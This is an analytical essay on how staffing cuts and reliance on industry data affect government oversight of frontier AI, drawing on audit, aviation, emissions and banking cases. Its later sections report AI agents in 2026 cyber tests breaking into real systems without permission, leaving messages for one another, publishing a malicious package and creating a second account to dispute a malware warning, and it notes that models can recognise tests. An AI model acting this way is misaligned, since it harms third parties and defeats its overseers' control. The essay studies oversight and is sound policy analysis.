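Turnover can also be useful. In a 2018 presentation of the Brazilian research, Akhtari and colleagues set the loss of skills against the possibility that new people might break up an entrenched bureaucracy. Newcomers are also useful in AI because technical knowledge goes out of date very fast. UK AISI's standard cyber tests became too easy for the best models within months. Someone who joined a government institute from an AI company two years ago may know less about how companies now train and test models than someone who left an AI company last week.

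The risk of skills going stale is a good argument for hiring from industry, but a weaker one for losing existing staff. Skills go stale mainly when people stop using them, and an evaluator who tests each new model as it arrives uses them all the time. Government staff can't easily keep up with unpublished work inside the companies, so an institute needs some recruits from industry, though probably not a third of its staff every year.

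Other parts of the job change more slowly. Most of what staff know about how power grids fail, how pathogens spread and how to design a fair trial will still hold in five years. So will much of what they learn about how to get a finding in front of a minister, or which agency holds the classified information needed to interpret it. A brilliant newcomer from an AI company may know none of this. Newcomers and veterans are more useful together, because the quickest way to pick up tacit knowledge is to work beside someone who has it. Hiring freezes and sudden dismissals make it less likely that their time in the job will overlap.

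CAISI is in a better position than NNSA was with Fogbank, because other people still do the same work. If its whole testing team left, their successors could visit UK AISI, much as the physicists visited a laboratory with a working laser. They would find it harder to recover what the team had learned in classified tests or from conversations with American developers.

Pay makes experienced staff hard to keep. IFP bases its cost estimate for CAISI on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, but says the centre would have to pay senior researchers and team leads more to compete with industry. Including overheads, each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year. CAISI's entire 2026 budget of about $15 million would cover about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing power.

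Some people accept lower pay in government because they think the work is important or because the job gives them access to information they couldn't get elsewhere. But the pay gap probably matters most for the people who are best at elicitation and reading transcripts, since AI companies need those skills for their own testing. If they leave sooner than their colleagues, an institute will lose skill faster than it loses staff.

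## What happens when regulators depend on industry's data?

A public body that has lost skilled staff still has to reach conclusions, and the companies it oversees usually hold the information it lacks. Relying on them is normal, since no regulator can watch every factory or read every line of an aircraft's software. But a company that supplies the evidence also influences the findings, sometimes without meaning to.

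A regulator can depend on industry for four things:

- It depends on a company for access if it can examine a product only when the company agrees, or only in the version the company hands over.
- It depends on a company for data if the company takes the measurements and the regulator reads them. NHTSA's crash reports on automated cars, for example, come from the companies themselves.
- It depends on industry for tools if companies build the tests, instruments or software that it uses.
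- It depends on industry for people if the checkers work for the company, recently did, or hope to.

A regulator can be independent in one of these ways but not another. CAISI runs its own tests, so it depends fairly little on developers' data, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

### Bias without lies

The simplest bias comes from selection. Suppose a developer has five equally reasonable ways to test how often a model gives dangerous help. The true rate is 30%, and each test is typically off by 5 percentage points in either direction. If the developer publishes only the lowest result, it will report about 24% on average, because the lowest of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16 standard errors, or about 6 points, below the true rate. The published number is a real measurement, and the developer may sincerely think it chose the best method.

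Framing can have as large an effect. UK AISI's estimate of the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete rose about sevenfold when it raised the cap on the number of tokens they could use. A company that published only the lower figure and mentioned the cap in a footnote could lead regulators to underestimate its model without saying anything false.

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) describes how companies can gain control over a regulator through the sheer amount and cost of information. She calls this information capture, and it doesn't require the jobs, favours or political pressure behind ordinary regulatory capture. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court can strike the rule down if they ignore an important one. Nothing limits how much anyone can send,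 so companies have good reason to put every study and objection on the record in case they later sue. Agency staff spend their time working through it all, and groups with less money give up.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) looked at 90 air pollution rules. Industry wrote about 81% of the comments and public interest groups about 4%. This shows that the agency spent its time mostly on industry's information, but it doesn't prove that the rules were bad, since companies may simply have had more to say about their own emissions.

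Staff cuts make it harder for regulators to review long company submissions. At 20 pages an hour, reading 5,000 pages takes 250 hours, or about a week and a half for a team of four and more than six weeks for one person. AI models can now summarise submissions of that length quickly, although companies can use the same models to make them longer.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to correct these biases comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. The state required certain polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly selected about half for a new audit system and left the rest with the old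 one.

Under the new system, plants no longer picked their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated about 20% of the measurements, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% really did, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. In all, 29% of readings wrongly showed a plant complying. The new system reduced that share by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

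Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and mostly at the plants that polluted most. This is a moderate effect, but the researchers hadn't changed the pollution limits or the penalties. Plants presumably cut their pollution because the regulator, which could shut them down, was now likely to learn about serious violations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or rechecking. It also concerned measurements that an engineer can repeat a few weeks later, while many AI findings are harder to reproduce.

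*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a companion experiment by the same economists, suggests that more staff alone may not help much. The regulator roughly doubled its inspections of randomly chosen plants, but compliance improved only slightly. Inspectors had already been using their judgement to visit the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly went to plants with less to find. In Gujarat, at least, changing whom the auditors worked for did more than adding inspections.

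### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft through delegated oversight, in which a regulator lets the company it oversees, or someone that company pays, do the checking. Boeing employees examined much of the design on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's managers selected these employees, and Boeing still paid them. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of them.

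In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) described how the FAA's reliance on Boeing failed. In its safety case, Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS failure within about four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this test, but none told the FAA. Of the employees in this role who answered a 2016 survey, 39% said they had felt undue pressure.

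Boeing had also changed MCAS late in development so that it could move the tail's stabiliser by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 and act at low speeds. Some FAA staff heard about the changes, but Boeing did not update the safety assessment it had submitted, so the people judging the risk were working from an old description.

A larger FAA office might well have noticed, because the ratio of 1 to 33 left little time to ask what had changed since the last document. But I wouldn't put staffing first, and neither did the committee, which gave more weight to Boeing's commercial pressure, its concealment of information and the FAA's deference to the company. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the one prosecutors charged.

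More measurement wouldn't have helped with the last failure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. Congress has since required the FAA to approve each employee whom a manufacturer of large aircraft picks to act on the agency's behalf.

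### The Volkswagen emissions fraud

Volkswagen deceived regulators in a different way, by programming its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test. The test ran indoors on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew. The software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and down on the road.

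The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder, Besch et al., 2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly complied.

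Staffing explains little of this. The university team was small and its grant was less than $100,000, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could easily have afforded. The EPA already used portable instruments on trucks, whose makers had cheated in the 1990s, but not routinely on diesel cars. More staff running the same indoor test would have got the same wrong answer. In 2011, the European Commission's own researchers published road measurements that showed diesel cars emitting far above the limit, and national authorities did little in response.

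The outsiders found the gap, but it took pressure from regulators to make Volkswagen explain it. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

AI evaluators face a version of the same problem, since models can recognise tests, although nobody has to program them to do it.

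### Testing by invitation

American testing of frontier models depends on the companies mainly for access. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out that the June 2026 executive order left this access voluntary. Under the unpublished framework that followed, officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, not for early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training). Fortune (2026) also reports that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models.

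Here too the evidence is selective, though the government did some of the selecting. Testing the launch version makes sense if the concern is how customers will use it, but it reveals much less about a model that a company uses only internally, or about what a model could do before the company trained it to refuse.

Voluntary access can still be very good, as CAISI's work with unguarded models shows, whereas a company under a legal order might hand over only what the order specified. Developers also have reason to stay on good terms with the government after June's export controls on Anthropic's models, which the Center for American Progress calls unprecedented. But the power to ban a model is a poor substitute for the power to inspect it, and may even discourage openness, because a developer that shares an alarming result now risks losing its product.

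### System cards

Outsiders depend heavily on system cards for data. These are often detailed and candid, and sometimes include findings that embarrass the developer, but all three biases can affect them.

The company has usually decided whether a model needs a system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The company also chooses which tests to include, how many tokens to allow, and which older model to use for comparison. The length of the cards is also a problem. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, was already about 120 pages long. A reader with a few days can check whether the conclusions follow from the results, but checking the results themselves would require access to the model, the test questions and the transcripts.

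California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish reports on new frontier models and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks. It does much less to stop developers from choosing tests that give accurate but flattering results, and it doesn't give the state a right to run its own tests.

### A chemistry test from Scale AI

CAISI has also turned to industry for tools. Scale AI, which builds tests and data for AI developers and governments, began a research partnership with CAISI in February 2025 and released the partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. It has 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

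Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, chance would move a score by only about 2 points, so it doesn't explain the gap. More worryingly, models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they had recognised a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

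Scale describes the benchmark as a way to study how much a model helps a novice. It is at best indirect evidence of that, because it scores only the models' answers. RAND's trial tested this more directly, by comparing novices working with and without models.

This dependence looks fairly healthy. The government picked the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train on them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the government has to analyse the results and make the decisions. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after the partnership began. There is no sign that this affected DualChem, but the purchase is a good reason for CAISI to hold its own copy of the questions and answers, and to have enough chemists to write some that Scale has never seen.

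Fenkell also says Scale could "easily" repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about, although the first benchmark took 20 months to appear.

### The self-regulator that doesn't exist yet

The largest proposed transfer of oversight to industry is a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for such a body to test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

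The administration took up the idea that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the plan. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) covers the split among the companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead by themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they planned to do so without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

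The White House meanwhile chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed an accord that commits developers to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees everything. The accord creates no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

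The Super Intelligence Force is a government task force that reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a separate self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. But the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. One of its leaders is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

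The self-regulator, whose working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, was still a plan in early December 2026, with no sign of a launch and no government mandate. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, its organisers wanted it to support outside testing, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, but had not decided whether it would test models itself. Some organisers doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests.

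The same summary shows how few experts are available. It lists Paul Christiano as a possible scientific adviser and describes him as both an adviser to CAISI and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. The organisers hadn't approached everyone on their list, so he may never have been asked.

The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. Brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A body that three companies set up without government oversight would share little with FINRA beyond its funding model. Even a self-regulator like FINRA has limits. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace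 public oversight. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes a different complaint, accusing the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

The accord's outside auditors pose the same problem as Gujarat's did. They report to a committee of the company's board, and the company will presumably choose and pay them unless somebody decides otherwise.

### When company data can be trusted

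Critics tend to understate the case for relying on industry. Developers know their models best, and they have the logs, the computing power and most of the specialists. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems aren't suited to detecting AI's risks or judging companies' safeguards. Companies also disclose things that nobody else would easily find. Anthropic, for instance, reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing.

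But a government that delegates work because it lacks expertise will also lack the expertise to check that work. The FAA was roughly in this position with MCAS.

American power plants show that company data can be sound. Under the Acid Rain Program, which began in the 1990s, plants measure their own sulphur dioxide with instruments in the chimney and send the EPA hourly figures. The instruments must pass regular accuracy tests, and the EPA screens the data electronically and audits some plants. If an instrument breaks, the plant must fill the gap with an estimate, which gets higher as more data is missing, so plants have a good reason to keep their instruments working. An AI regulator could copy this by treating a model as dangerous in any area where the developer hasn't submitted adequate results.

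The evidence supports a fairly modest minimum of independent checking. Companies shouldn't choose or directly pay their auditors, and someone independent should repeat a random share of the auditors' work, as in Gujarat. Some tests should be unpredictable to the company, like those that caught Volkswagen. The regulator also needs the underlying records and prompt notice of any major change, which the FAA didn't reliably get from Boeing. No one has tried this combination on AI developers, and the Gujarat trial didn't compare different rates of rechecking, so its 20% rate isn't necessarily the best one.

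If a system card contains 50 results, 5 of them misleading, an evaluator who repeats 10 at random has a 69% chance of checking at least one misleading result. If only one result is misleading, the chance is 20%. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing a general slant than at finding a single crucial error, so evaluators should repeat the few most important results every time and sample the rest.

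A company can expect to lose by misleading a regulator when the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. The penalty therefore has to exceed about one and a half times the gain if the chance of getting caught is 69%, and five times the gain if the chance is 20%.

Proposals differ on who should do the checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they don't depend on developers' money. It also objects to the government assessing its own work, since the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would station independent examiners inside the companies, as regulators do at big banks and nuclear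 plants. The examiners would see decisions as the companies made them, but they might also come to think like the people they examine. For that reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant.

A check has little effect if nothing happens to a company that fails it, no matter who does the checking. The regulator in Gujarat could close plants. CAISI can't fine anyone, and its main penalty would be to publish a result that contradicts a developer's own model card, which it apparently can't do for American models.

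## How much later are problems found?

A government that doesn't measure something for itself usually still hears about problems, from a company, a journalist or a victim, but it hears later. When the problem lies in an AI model, this detection lag has five parts:

- getting access to the model, or to the records of what it did
- waiting while evaluators finish other work
- running the tests
- interpreting the results
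- telling somebody who has the power to act

Adding staff shortens the time spent waiting, testing and interpreting results. It does less to speed up getting access or telling others about the findings, which depend mostly on law, secrecy and working relationships. If access takes eight weeks and testing takes two, doubling the number of testers saves about one of the ten weeks.

No study has directly measured how long it takes to find problems with AI. The best evidence comes from simple calculations, other kinds of oversight, and events in 2026.

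### Why a modest cut can cause a long wait

Suppose four new models arrive at a testing institute in an average month, and its one team can test six. Models arrive at random and test times vary a lot (the gaps between arrivals and the test times both follow exponential distributions), and the team tests models in the order they arrive. The average time from arrival to result is then 1 / (6 − 4), or half a month. If the team loses a quarter of its capacity, leaving it able to test 4.5 models a month, the average rises to 1 / (4.5 − 4), or two months.

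The chance of a result within a month is 1 − e^(−(capacity − arrivals)), with both rates per month.

| Tests the team can do per month | Models arriving per month | Average time to a result | Chance of a result within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.5 months | 86% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 month | 63% |
| 4.5 | 4 | 2 months | 39% |
| 6 | 5.5 | 2 months | 39% |

A 25% cut makes the average time four times as long because it uses up most of the team's spare time. The original team is idle for a third of the month, so it can catch up after a slow test or a sudden rush of releases. The smaller team is idle for only a ninth. If capacity fell below four tests a month, the queue would grow for as long as models kept arriving. The last row shows an equally bad delay without any cut, because more models are arriving.

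In this example, the smaller team would overrun the 30-day window in the June executive order about three times in five.

Real institutes can test models out of order. Suppose one of the four models each month looks especially worrying, and the smaller team always tests that one next, as soon as it finishes its current job. The team then has a result for the worrying model in about half a month, the same as the average for all models before the cut. The other three take about two and a half months. Setting priorities can therefore protect an institute against a cut fairly well, provided that somebody can tell before testing which model is dangerous, because a dangerous model that looks routine will wait as long as the others.

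### How many trials does a rare failure need?

A smaller institute can also keep up with its queue by testing each model less, but then it will miss more problems. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing this behavior at least once in n trials is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 95% for 300 trials and 63% for 100.

An institute that ran 100 trials would therefore see no failures more than a third of the time, and would report a clean result in good faith. The failure would then be found in the next round of testing or after release, possibly months later. As with small survey samples, readers of the report would see no sign of trouble unless it stated the number of trials and what that number could detect.

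The number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing a rare failure is roughly three divided by the failure rate, or about 30,000 trials for a failure that happens once in 10,000. The number is often higher because trials aren't fully independent. For example, 300 runs of the same task may all miss a failure that only a different task would provoke.

### The backlog of software flaws

The US government runs a public queue like this, NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which lists known software security flaws, called CVEs after their numbering system. NIST's analysts add a severity score and a list of affected products, a step they call enrichment, and security teams use these details to decide what to fix first. Without them, the database's users may have little idea how serious a listed flaw is.

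The database developed a large backlog in early 2024 and has never cleared it. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that they were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. Analysts enriched almost 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a security conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

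On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every software flaw it lists. It still lists them all but now concentrates on those most likely to cause widespread damage. It marks the rest as lowest priority and has no date for enriching them. It did the same with the backlog of flaws published before March. NIST has also stopped routinely giving its own severity score when the organisation that submitted a flaw has already provided one. This saves work but removes an independent check, since that organisation is sometimes the company that made the software.

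This is a sensible way to run a queue that is growing faster than the staff can work. NIST acknowledges that the new criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and it invites users to email if they want one enriched. A flaw that the criteria miss now goes unenriched until someone outside NIST notices that it matters. NIST also gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are already exploiting, so its priorities depend partly on the information reaching CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff.

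The backlog began a year before the 2025 staff cuts. It exists mostly because capacity fell relative to the workload, even as output reached a record. NIST doesn't say how much of the workload's growth comes from AI. Most of the growth since 2020 came before models could find serious flaws on their own, but such models are presumably adding to it now.

### Banks, smog and the effect of being watched

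Longer lags can also lead to more problems, because people behave differently when they expect nobody to check. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) looked at a US bank regulator that closed some of its field offices, and compared the banks those offices had supervised with other banks, before and after the closures. The affected banks took on more debt relative to their capital, and their risk of failure rose.

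The banks still had a regulator, but its examiners were now further away, so the result is evidence about local knowledge and regular contact as much as about the number of examiners. Regulators also don't choose which offices to close at random, although the comparison with other banks partly addresses this.

Air pollution monitoring provides clearer evidence. To save money, many American stations measure particles only one day in six, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou (2021) used daily satellite images to compare the air over those stations on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some were helping to keep the official readings low.

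The average gap is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, since the weather doesn't follow a six-day calendar. The official record therefore slightly understated pollution, and analyzing the official data alone could not have revealed this. An AI regulator that tests on a predictable schedule could see a similar gap. It could avoid most of the problem by testing at random times, which costs no more.

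A regulator can take years to act on a problem it has found, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank. The bank failed in March 2023, when customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. In a review that April, the Federal Reserve found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They were still planning to downgrade its rating for that risk when the bank failed.

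Staffing contributed to this. From 2016 to 2022 the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, so supervisors per dollar of assets fell by about 29%. But the review put more weight on a change of attitude. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. The examiners already had the information that mattered most, and more examiners under the same pressure might well have issued more warnings that went unresolved.

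### Who knew about Claude Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything like it. Parts of the government knew about the model almost immediately, and Anthropic said it had briefed both CISA and the Commerce Department on what it could do. But Axios reported on 21 April that CISA did not have access, although more than 40 companies and organisations did, the NSA was using the model, and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

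Nobody has explained publicly why CISA was left out. Staffing is one possibility. The agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, had just told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like", and Axios suggested that turmoil at CISA may have slowed its efforts to get access. But an explanation specific to CISA is less likely because the Treasury was also still negotiating for access, as was the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on behalf of civilian agencies. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon also doesn't explain much, since the NSA is part of the Defense Department and had the model anyway.

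The most likely cause is that the government had no standing arrangement for such a release. Anthropic decided who got the model, and each agency had to ask. IFP points out that officials had more than a year of warning that models were approaching this level of hacking ability. They could have settled the terms of access in that time, which would have required very few staff.

The delay mattered because operators of power grids, banks and water systems look to CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first. An agency without access to the model could only pass on what others said about it. California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, was in that position. Its bulletin for organisations in the state, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), relies on Anthropic's account of the model's abilities and on press reports that three people had gained unauthorised access to it. The bulletin was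 a useful warning, but the centre had no way to check these claims.

The NSA did have access to Mythos. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner said the agency's head, General Joshua Rudd, had told him privately that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours in authorised tests. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* stresses that this was a drill, not a real attack, and that no official NSA statement confirms it. If Warner's account is right, the government had found the problem, but secrecy limited who else heard about it. There was a good reason for the secrecy, because announcing that classified systems are easy to break into invites people to try. But civilian agencies and companies with similar weaknesses could have used the warning, and they got it second-hand from a senator.

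The next day the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. According to the Brennan Center, it apparently did so because another company had told it about a loophole in the models' safeguards. CAISI had tested the model days earlier, but officials seem to have acted on a finding from outside the government.

Staff shortages may have had more effect on how officials learned about AI in general. IFP says briefings for policymakers tend to be vague, and are infrequent because too few experts are available to give them. A minister or agency head who hears from an expert twice a year can be six months behind even if nobody has withheld information.

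### The break-ins of summer 2026

Between April and July 2026, models from at least four companies broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. These cases are the closest thing so far to a direct test of detection, because investigators later established when most of the break-ins happened and when somebody noticed. The table also includes UK AISI's July incident, in which none of the attacks succeeded.

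| Model or test, and target | When it happened | When the developer or institute knew | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google's model, three companies | May | End of July | 18 September |
| Meta's model, one company | Not disclosed | By 5 August | 5 August |
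| UK AISI's tests, several people and organisations | 25–28 July | By 5 August | 5 August |

The most serious break-in was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI had several chances to prevent it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents (models that act by themselves) were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue.

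A second alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI shut down the software that the agents had taken over, but it resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and the agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems four days later.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the attack that week, largely with its own AI tools, and recognised that an AI agent was behind it, but didn't know whose. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later the two companies compared stolen passwords and found that they were probably investigating the same event. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly admitted its model's role on 21 July.

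The break-in happened 46 days after the first sign, and OpenAI took 55 days from that sign to understand what its agents had done. It didn't have to spend any of that time getting access, because the agents were running on its own computers. Several teams each saw part of the problem, and the incident responders didn't realise what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI is not short of money, but it may have had too few security staff to watch that much agent activity.

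After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. OpenAI had just shown what to look for, which made the search easier, but almost all of the delay came from Anthropic not having looked earlier.

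Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public code library. PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. But nobody knew until July that an AI model in a safety test had written it.

These incidents were also rare, occurring in 6 of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an outside evaluator would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. UK AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, a rate of up to 16%, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access and chosen two particular tasks. Ten attempts under those conditions would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

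### Google, Meta and the attacks that outsiders found

Google learned of its model's break-ins two to three months after they happened, and the public learned of them seven weeks after that. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google found out at the end of July and decided it didn't need to disclose the break-ins publicly. Google's reason was that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. That may be a fair judgement about the damage, but other developers used the same testing contractor, Irregular, and would have benefited from knowing.

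Irregular also ran the tests in which Meta's and Anthropic's models got out. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular told Reuters Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. One wrongly configured test setup thus affected several of the world's largest AI developers, and each had to discover it separately. A public body that received incident reports from all of them could have spotted the pattern after the first. No such body existed, and the incidents became known through company statements and the press. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

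Outside researchers found some of the attacks. Simon Willison, a programmer who logs such cases on his website, records in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026) that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, another public code library, in May. Three independent researchers reported the attack in September. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents that had begun on 12 May, almost five months before Wikimedia announced the discovery. Most were edits to practice pages and did little harm.

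AI agents sometimes targeted governments. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website and tried to hack American ones. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, which did not process them.

### Would more government staff have helped?

No government agency seems to have discovered any of the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's or Meta's models. Even a fully staffed CAISI would probably have missed them, because the evidence was in the records of the companies' own internal tests. CAISI's agreements let it test developers' models but are not known to give it those records. American officials mostly had to wait for the companies to tell them, and politicians responded after the news was public. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter of concern in August. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed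 OpenAI late that month, about five weeks after the company's first public statement.

UK AISI's experience supports this explanation. It published its account eight days after its own incident ended, sooner than Google and far sooner than Anthropic. UK AISI has skilled staff, but it also had all the records, because the tests were its own. Even so, while the worst of the tests was still running, an outsider on the code-sharing site GitHub publicly warned that the agent's contribution contained malware. The agent created a second account to dispute the warning.

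A legal duty to report incidents would only partly shorten the lag. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report certain serious safety incidents to the state, but the period starts when the developer discovers them. If the law covered Anthropic's April break-ins at all, the 15 days would have begun in late July. To shorten the delay before discovery, someone at the company or at a public body with a right to see the records would have to read them sooner.

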